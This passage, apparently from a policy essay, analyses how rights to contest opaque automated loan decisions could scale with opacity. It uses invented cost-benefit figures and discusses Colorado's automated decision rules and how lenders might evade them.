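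When an outside company builds the model, it and the lender can each blame the other for a wrong refusal. Baesens and colleagues state that a lender that uses a foundation model keeps its duties on explainability and fairness. But the cause of the error may be hard to locate, because the prediction depends both on how the supplier trained the model and on the loan records that the lender gives it as examples.

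The applicant should not have to settle that argument. She dealt with the bank, so the bank should answer to her and recover its costs from the supplier if their contract allows. Where the SCHUFA ruling applies, she can also challenge the company that supplied the score.

Contracts also matter because a supplier that updates its model without keeping the old version could make a disputed decision impossible to reproduce. By the time our applicant objects, the bank might be unable to run the model that refused her. Landau and colleagues say that an agency must be able to reproduce a disputed decision, with the same inputs giving the same output, and must therefore keep records of every version of the system. They want agencies to require contestability in their tenders and contracts from the start, and a bank could do the same.

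If many banks rent the same model, one fault could lead all of them to refuse the same person, and an appeal to one bank would not help her with the others. Baesens and colleagues warn of such shared weaknesses. They also see a possible benefit in experts testing a widely used model once and sharing their findings, although each bank would still have to check how the model performs on its own customers.

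### When a challenge makes the system better

A successful challenge can also improve accuracy. If our applicant proves that another woman with the same name missed the payment, the bank can remove it from the applicant's file and add it to the other woman's if it is missing there.

Appeals can also help a bank check its refusals, because when it reverses one and makes the loan, it learns whether the borrower repays. If most of these borrowers repay, the model probably overestimated the risk of lending to people like them.

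Landau and colleagues give an example from health care in which the legal test is whether a treatment is medically necessary. They argue that the factors in the software must not become the only way to prove necessity, and that a patient must be able to raise others on appeal. If reviewers keep accepting the same missing factor, the developers know to add it to the model.

The bank should be careful about what it learns from appeals, because people who appeal are not typical of everyone it refuses. They may be better educated, have more free time or be more certain that they are right. A model that learned only from their cases might become more accurate for people like them without improving for those who never appeal. The bank could guard against this by also checking a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

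## How could a rule that scales with opacity be designed?

To write a useful law that gives people more power to contest decisions nobody can explain, a legislature has to decide which parts of that power will grow, when they will grow, and who will bear the consequences of the mistakes that the extra power causes. The easiest law to pass would let anyone complain and require the decision maker to reply, but it would do little for our applicant, because her bank could reply by running the same file through the same model.

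### What should grow?

A legislature could add seven things to a bare right to complain.

| Addition | What it does for someone facing an opaque system | Should it grow with opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| More information | Helps her find a fact she can dispute | Yes, as far as the information exists |
| What-if queries | Show whether a corrected file would have changed the result | Yes |
| A lower triggering standard | Gets her a review before she can prove an error | Yes |
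| A fresh decision | Has a reviewer judge her evidence without relying on the score | Yes |
| A shifted burden of proof | Makes the bank lose if the facts stay unclear | Yes, if the stakes are high |
| Suspension | Lets her keep what she has during the review | No, it should depend on the stakes |
| A ban | Protects people who never object | Only if the harm is severe and hard to undo |

Information is the easiest of these to provide, but it has to be specific. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's new rules, gives an example in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. An employer that tells a rejected applicant it considered her "employment information" has told her almost nothing. If it tells her that it counted four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute the count, the requirement or the way the employer applied it. A bank that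 uses a points table can always give a reason like that, but one that uses a learned model sometimes can't, and its applicants then need powers that don't depend on being given a reason.

A rule can greatly lower the evidence needed to start a review without lowering the evidence needed to overturn a decision. A bank that reverses a loan refusal on weak evidence may lose the whole amount, whereas starting a review on the same evidence takes only some of a reviewer's time.

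Whether a decision is suspended during a review should depend only on the stakes. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law published *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, a first draft of the rules for the state's new act on automated decisions. The draft would have suspended adverse decisions during a review "where possible", however easy or hard the system was to understand.

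### Three tiers for a loan

A regulator could sort systems by opacity using the test described earlier, which checks the bank's stated reasons for 100 past refusals. Suppose the law treats a system as "explained" if the reasons hold up in at least 80 cases, and as "unexplained" otherwise. A system also counts as unexplained if the bank keeps its reasons secret or declines the test.

The law also needs a way to measure how much is at stake in a decision. Being refused a store credit card is a nuisance, and being refused a personal loan is more serious. If a bank refuses to renew someone's mortgage, they may have to sell their home.

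| Decision | Explained system | Unexplained system |
|---|---|---|
| Store credit card | Basic review | Basic review |
| Personal loan | Basic review | Assisted review |
| Renewing the mortgage on her home | Basic review, and the old mortgage continues meanwhile | The bank must prove its case, and the old mortgage continues meanwhile |

In a *basic review*, the applicant gets notice, the bank's main reasons as far as it has any, and the data it used. She can have errors corrected and the system rerun, and a person with authority to change the result considers whatever she sends. Under a provision in Colorado's August draft, her word would be enough to establish that an entry was inaccurate if the company got it from somebody else and had no documents to support it. That would settle the dispute about the missed payment if the bank had no such documents, whatever type of model it used.

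An *assisted review* also lets the applicant make perhaps ten what-if queries. The bank answers only "approved" or "refused", which makes its model harder to copy. Any specific doubt is enough to start the review, such as an absurd answer to a query or a report from the bank that a third of its equally good models would have approved her. The reviewer looks at her payslips, debts and explanations and forms a view before seeing the score. She still has to persuade the reviewer that the refusal was wrong.

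In the mortgage case, once she raises a specific doubt, the bank has to show that she can't keep up the payments, and the model's score doesn't count as proof. (The EU's product liability presumption similarly requires the claimant to do something first.) If the bank has no evidence besides the score after 45 days, it renews the mortgage. A bank that uses the model because it has no other way to judge borrowers would lose many of these disputes, so it would probably not use the model for mortgage renewals.

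A ban would have much the same effect on the bank, but it would also protect people who never object. That protection matters most when few people appeal and the harm can't be undone, for example when software decides which patients to take off a transplant list. For a mortgage, where the old loan can continue during the review, the burden of proof may be enough.

The published table gets a basic review in every row. The bank can move its secret table out of the stricter tiers at any time by disclosing it. The learned model stays in them until somebody can explain it or the bank replaces it. These tiers apply only to people who are refused something they asked for. When an agency tells people to repay money, as under Robodebt, it should always bear the burden of proof.

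### What shifting the burden would cost

Shifting the burden of proof is the strongest addition short of a ban, but it also does the most harm when the applicant is wrong. An example with invented numbers shows how to weigh the two effects. Nobody has measured how the rates in the example change with opacity.

Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people, 800 of them wrongly. If the system is transparent, 30% of the wrongly refused appeal and 70% of those appeals succeed, so the lender corrects 168 errors. If the system is opaque and the procedure stays the same, only 10% appeal and 30% of them win, which corrects 24. If the law then shifts the burden of proof to the lender, appealing looks more worthwhile, so 25% appeal and 60% of them win, which corrects 120.

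The shift also encourages appeals from the 9,200 people the lender was right to refuse. Under the ordinary procedure, 5% of them appeal and 2% of those appeals succeed. When the lender has to prove its case, 10% appeal and 15% of those appeals succeed, because the lender sometimes can't prove that a correct refusal was correct.

| | Transparent system | Opaque system, same procedure | Opaque system, burden shifted |
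|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals from people wrongly refused | 240 | 80 | 200 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 168 | 24 | 120 |
| Appeals from people rightly refused | 460 | 460 | 920 |
| Right refusals reversed | 9 | 9 | 138 |
| Total appeals | 700 | 540 | 1,120 |
| Mistakes remaining, of both kinds | 641 | 785 | 818 |

Shifting the burden recovers most of the corrections that opacity prevented, but the total number of mistakes goes up, from 785 to 818. It is a good trade only if a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong reversal. Let H be the harm of a wrong refusal that nobody corrects, F the harm of reversing a right refusal, and c the cost of one review. The shift corrects 120 − 24 = 96 more errors, reverses 138 − 9 = 129 more right refusals, and requires 1,120 − 540 = 580 more reviews. It is therefore worthwhile if

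96H > 129F + 580c.

Dividing by 96 gives H > 1.34F + 6.04c. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the condition fails even when reviews cost nothing.

Suppose a wrongly refused applicant for a personal loan pays $1,000 more in interest elsewhere, a wrong reversal costs the lender an average of $3,000 in unpaid debt, and a review costs $150. Shifting the burden would then bring a benefit of $96,000 at a cost of $474,000, so the burden should stay where it is. Now suppose that wrongly ending a disability benefit does $12,000 of harm through debt and eviction, wrongly paying it does $4,000 of harm, and a review costs $300. Shifting the burden would then bring a benefit of $1,152,000 at a cost of $690,000. With these figures, the benefit would exceed the cost whenever H, the harm of a wrong decision to the person, is above about $7,200. This is why the tiers shift the burden for a home mortgage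 but not for a personal loan.

Regulators could measure c more easily than H or F, but they don't always try. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. Some of the cost comes before the first appeal. The lenders' association AFSA (2026) pointed out that a company has to find qualified reviewers, train them, give them access to the evidence, and keep records of what they do. A large bank can spread these costs over many more refusals than a small one.

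The result depends heavily on how often people win appeals they should lose. If reviews were free and both mistakes equally harmful, the shift would break even when about 11% of the rightly refused people who appealed won. If the lender keeps good records and only 5% of these people win, the shift adds 37 wrong reversals instead of 129. It is then worthwhile even if H equals F, as long as a review costs less than about a tenth of H.

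What-if queries could help too. Suppose half of the 920 rightly refused people try a few queries, find that nothing they could prove would change the result, and give up. If the others win as often as before, the condition becomes 96H > 60F + 120c, which is much easier to meet. But someone with a good case might give up as well. If the model itself is at fault, the queries only show her what the faulty model would do, and the bank should tell her so.

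The condition leaves out how one successful appeal can help other people. If one of the 96 extra corrections revealed a fault behind 50 other wrong refusals, and the lender had to reopen those too, the left side would rise to 146H. The shift could then be worthwhile even if H equaled F, provided reviews were very cheap.

### Does the rule penalise the more accurate system?

A lender might object that it chose the opaque model because that model makes fewer mistakes, and that a scaling rule punishes it for that choice. The invented example can test this objection if all the rates stay the same but the points table wrongly refuses 800 people and the learned model only 600.

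Under the ordinary procedure, the table leaves 641 mistakes of both kinds after appeals. The model leaves 591, which is 50 fewer, even though its applicants find it much harder to win. If the law then shifts the burden of proof for the model alone, the model leaves 510 wrong refusals and 141 wrong reversals. That makes 651 mistakes, 10 more than the table.

The objection is correct if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. But if a wrong refusal is as bad as five wrong reversals, the scores, where lower is better, are 3,169 for the table, 2,919 for the model under the ordinary procedure, and 2,691 for the model with the burden shifted. The rule then further improves the more accurate system, ignoring the cost of reviews.

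Accuracy should affect the tier in another way, because shifting the burden of proof can correct fewer errors when fewer refusals are wrong, but nearly as many people who were rightly refused can take advantage of it. With only 200 wrong refusals in 10,000, the condition becomes H > 5.7F + 21.7c, which few decisions would meet. A lender that can prove such a low error rate should therefore keep the ordinary burden of proof, even if nobody can explain its model.

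The bank would have to prove its model's error rate, which is expensive for loans because it would need to approve a small random sample of the applicants the model rejected and see how many repaid. The regulator should also check which groups the remaining errors affect, because the error rate could be 2% overall but 15% for recent immigrants.

### Steps or a slope?

Under the tiers, a bank whose reasons hold up in 79 of 100 cases has heavier duties than one whose reasons hold up in 80, though the difference may be due to chance. A rule could instead increase the applicant's power a little with each point of opacity.

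Some powers can increase gradually with opacity. A law could grant one more what-if query for every few points of opacity, or give people longer to appeal. But the old mortgage can't partly continue during the review, and a court would struggle to apply 63% of a burden of proof. A gradual scale would also give people a reason to dispute every point. Someone contesting a small loan might first have to argue about whether the model's opacity was 61 or 64.

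A bank can also pass a threshold by luck. If 75% of its reasons actually hold up, it has about a 15% chance of reaching 80% in a sample of 100 cases. If it can take the test three times and keep the best result, the chance rises to about 38%. With a sample of 400, the chance on a single attempt falls to about 1%. A regulator should therefore use larger samples for banks near the threshold and not let them retake the test just to keep their best result.

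A threshold also gives a bank no reason to improve once it has passed. A sliding scale is better here, but adding a middle tier, publishing scores or periodically raising the pass mark would provide some of the same incentive.

A regulator could avoid most of the testing by sorting the easy cases first. The European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) would do this for public bodies. The rules list some systems that always need an impact assessment and others that never do. Everything else is screened, and needs an assessment if the risk is at least substantial. The riskiest systems also require review by an expert board and public participation. These rules sort systems by risk, and they require a report from the agency instead of giving the affected person a right, but the same structure would work for opacity. Published points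 tables could count as explained without a test and secret systems as unexplained, so the regulator would only need to test the systems in between.

### How much should the law spell out?

Legislators also have to decide how precisely to word each right. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right of challenge in the United States, modeled on due process, and sorts such rights into four types. A right can be a *rule*, which fixes in advance what has to happen, or a *standard*, which leaves room for judgment. Either kind can be mainly procedural, or it can be substantive and bear on the result. Here is an example of each type for our bank. The first three are adapted from Colorado's August draft or the act behind it, and the fourth is invented.

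| | Mostly procedure | Mostly substance |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The bank must finish a review within 45 days | An entry that she disputes and nobody can document counts as inaccurate |
| Standard | The bank must offer a meaningful human review if that is commercially reasonable | The bank may refuse her only for a good reason connected with repayment |

An applicant without a lawyer can enforce a rule more easily than a standard, because she can check for herself whether the bank has met a fixed limit such as 45 days. Standards can deal with cases that nobody foresaw, but the bank interprets them first. If it replies that a review wouldn't be commercially reasonable, she can't tell whether it is being honest, because she doesn't know what a review costs the bank.

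Colorado's August draft tried to clarify that phrase. It listed seven factors, none of them decisive, including how much harm the decision did, whether anyone could reverse it, the company's size and the cost of the review. But the company would have to show with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. If the decision was a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", the draft presumed that a review was reasonable unless the company proved that reviewing the decision would be impossible or pointless.

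The draft's examples work much like tiers. In one example, a landlord's system predicts that a tenant won't pay her rent, although her record is accurate and spotless. The landlord would have to audit the system and, if it couldn't be fixed, make a new decision based on the tenant's own evidence. A shopper who is refused a store card gets a much more limited review, which ends once the reviewer confirms that the system worked as intended and that her credit score was too low. The difference comes mainly from the stakes, but whether the tenant gets a new decision also depends on whether the system can be fixed.

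The same draft set a strict threshold for opacity. A company would breach its duty to inform the person if it couldn't explain how its system had influenced a decision or couldn't accurately give the principal reasons. Read literally, this would stop our bank from refusing anyone based on the learned model, even for a store card. But it might not have applied to ordinary loan refusals, because a lender already required to send a notice under federal credit law could add some details about the system and the applicant's rights to that notice instead of writing a separate Colorado explanation.

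Rules could sensibly govern deadlines, access to data and what happens when the bank doesn't answer, while a standard could govern whether the refusal was justified. The applicant would then know how to start a challenge and when she had won by default, and the reviewer could still consider facts that legislators hadn't anticipated.

Somebody must also check that these rights work in practice. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira et al., 2025) proposes a Contestability Assessment Scale that combines more than twenty criteria into a single score. The scale rates how well people can challenge a system, so a regulator could use it to check whether a bank provides what its tier requires, but not to decide which tier a system belongs in. Any combined score can hide a critical failure, though. If twenty criteria counted equally, a bank that gave its reviewers no authority to change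 a decision could still score 95%. The regulator should therefore set a minimum score for each essential criterion as well as for the total.

### Would banks understate how opaque their systems are?

In Canada, the answer "we don't know" earns the lowest score. If a rule counted that answer as opaque instead, a bank would at least gain by finding out how opaque its system is.

A bank could also make the sample easier by counting thousands of hopeless applications as refusals, such as those from people with no income. Its reasons would hold up in nearly all of these cases, so the regulator should draw some of the sample from applicants who fell just below the cut-off.

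Another way to avoid the rule is to present the system as simpler than it is. Crenshaw asked Colorado to confirm that its act doesn't cover tools that apply criteria people set in advance, such as "if-then" cut-offs, because such tools exercise no discretion. That exemption is reasonable for the published table. But a neural network may produce the score that a cut-off uses, so the exemption should depend on whether people can trace how that score was produced.

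### Would they choose simpler models?

Some lenders would switch to a model they could explain if the burden shifted to them. The harm of a wrong refusal, H, falls mostly on the applicant, but the lender bears c and most of F. If a legislature ignored the condition and shifted the burden for personal loans anyway, the lender in the example would pay $474,000 more for every 10,000 refusals, or about $47 each. It would switch if doing so cost less than that.

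This is a good result if the simpler model is almost as accurate. If it isn't, applicants may get more wrong refusals in exchange for better chances on appeal. The lender won't weigh those harms correctly because it sees only its own costs. An assisted review creates a weaker incentive, since it adds reviews and queries but doesn't make the lender lose cases it can't prove.

### Would a loan officer's signature get them out of it?

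If extra rights apply only when software decides alone, a bank can avoid them by having somebody sign each refusal. Colorado's regulators tried to prevent this by presuming, in certain circumstances, that a tool influenced a decision. If the presumption stands, the act applies. According to Crenshaw, the interim draft of October 2026 applied the presumption when the decision maker had reviewed the tool's output about a person and the decision was consistent with that output.

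Crenshaw objected that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and "penalizes accuracy", because a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool would trigger it. Companies would then have less reason to pay for human review. Agreement does prove little. If a tool and a person are each right about 95% of yes-or-no decisions, they must agree at least 90% of the time, even if the person never looks at the tool. But for the same reason, an outsider can't distinguish an independent reviewer from one who copies. The presumption only requires the company to show which it has, and the company is in a better position to do that.

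Colorado adopted its rules on 19 November 2026, and consistency seems no longer to matter. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the presumption now arises when the company looks at a tool's score, ranking or recommendation before or during the decision. The company can rebut it with evidence that the person who decided independently analyzed substantial other information, and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. In one official example, a hiring manager interviews every candidate, reviews work samples and also sees the scores. The company can probably rebut the presumption if it has evidence of that review, but not if the manager simply hires the first name on the ranked list.

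Evidence that the company has sometimes departed from the tool's output also counts. But a manager might occasionally overrule the tool just to build up a record, which would hurt any candidates the tool was right about. Time spent on each file and notes made before seeing the score would be harder to fake.

The rules were still not final in early December, and a court order had paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on the AI company xAI's challenge to the law. Even if the presumption took effect, it would settle only how much the software mattered, not whether anyone understood it.

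A rule based on opacity makes the signature less useful, because a refusal signed by an officer who doesn't know the reason is as unexplained as before. If the officer gives her own reasons, the regulator can test those too, for example by changing one of the facts she cited, giving the files to other officers, and seeing how often the decision changes.

### Would they stop using software, or stop lending?

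If the tiers applied only to machines, a bank might avoid them by going back to loan officers who decide by instinct. Applicants could then get decisions that were less accurate and no easier to understand. This is another reason for the rule to also cover unexplained refusals by people. A bank would then give up its model only if its officers could explain their decisions better or made fewer mistakes.

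Small lenders are in a harder position because they have to pay for a review function however few people use it. Some might stop making small loans. Colorado's August draft would have considered a company's size when judging whether a review was reasonable. That would have helped small lenders but given their customers weaker rights than customers of large banks. Small lenders could instead share an independent reviewer and split the fixed cost.

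Banks could also avoid refusals by discouraging people from applying. Suppose a bank's website asks visitors for a few details, runs the learned model, and tells some of them that they are "unlikely to qualify". Most will leave, and since the bank hasn't formally refused them, they have nothing to contest. A scaling rule would have to treat that message as a refusal, or the bank could keep using the model to turn people away without having to explain it.
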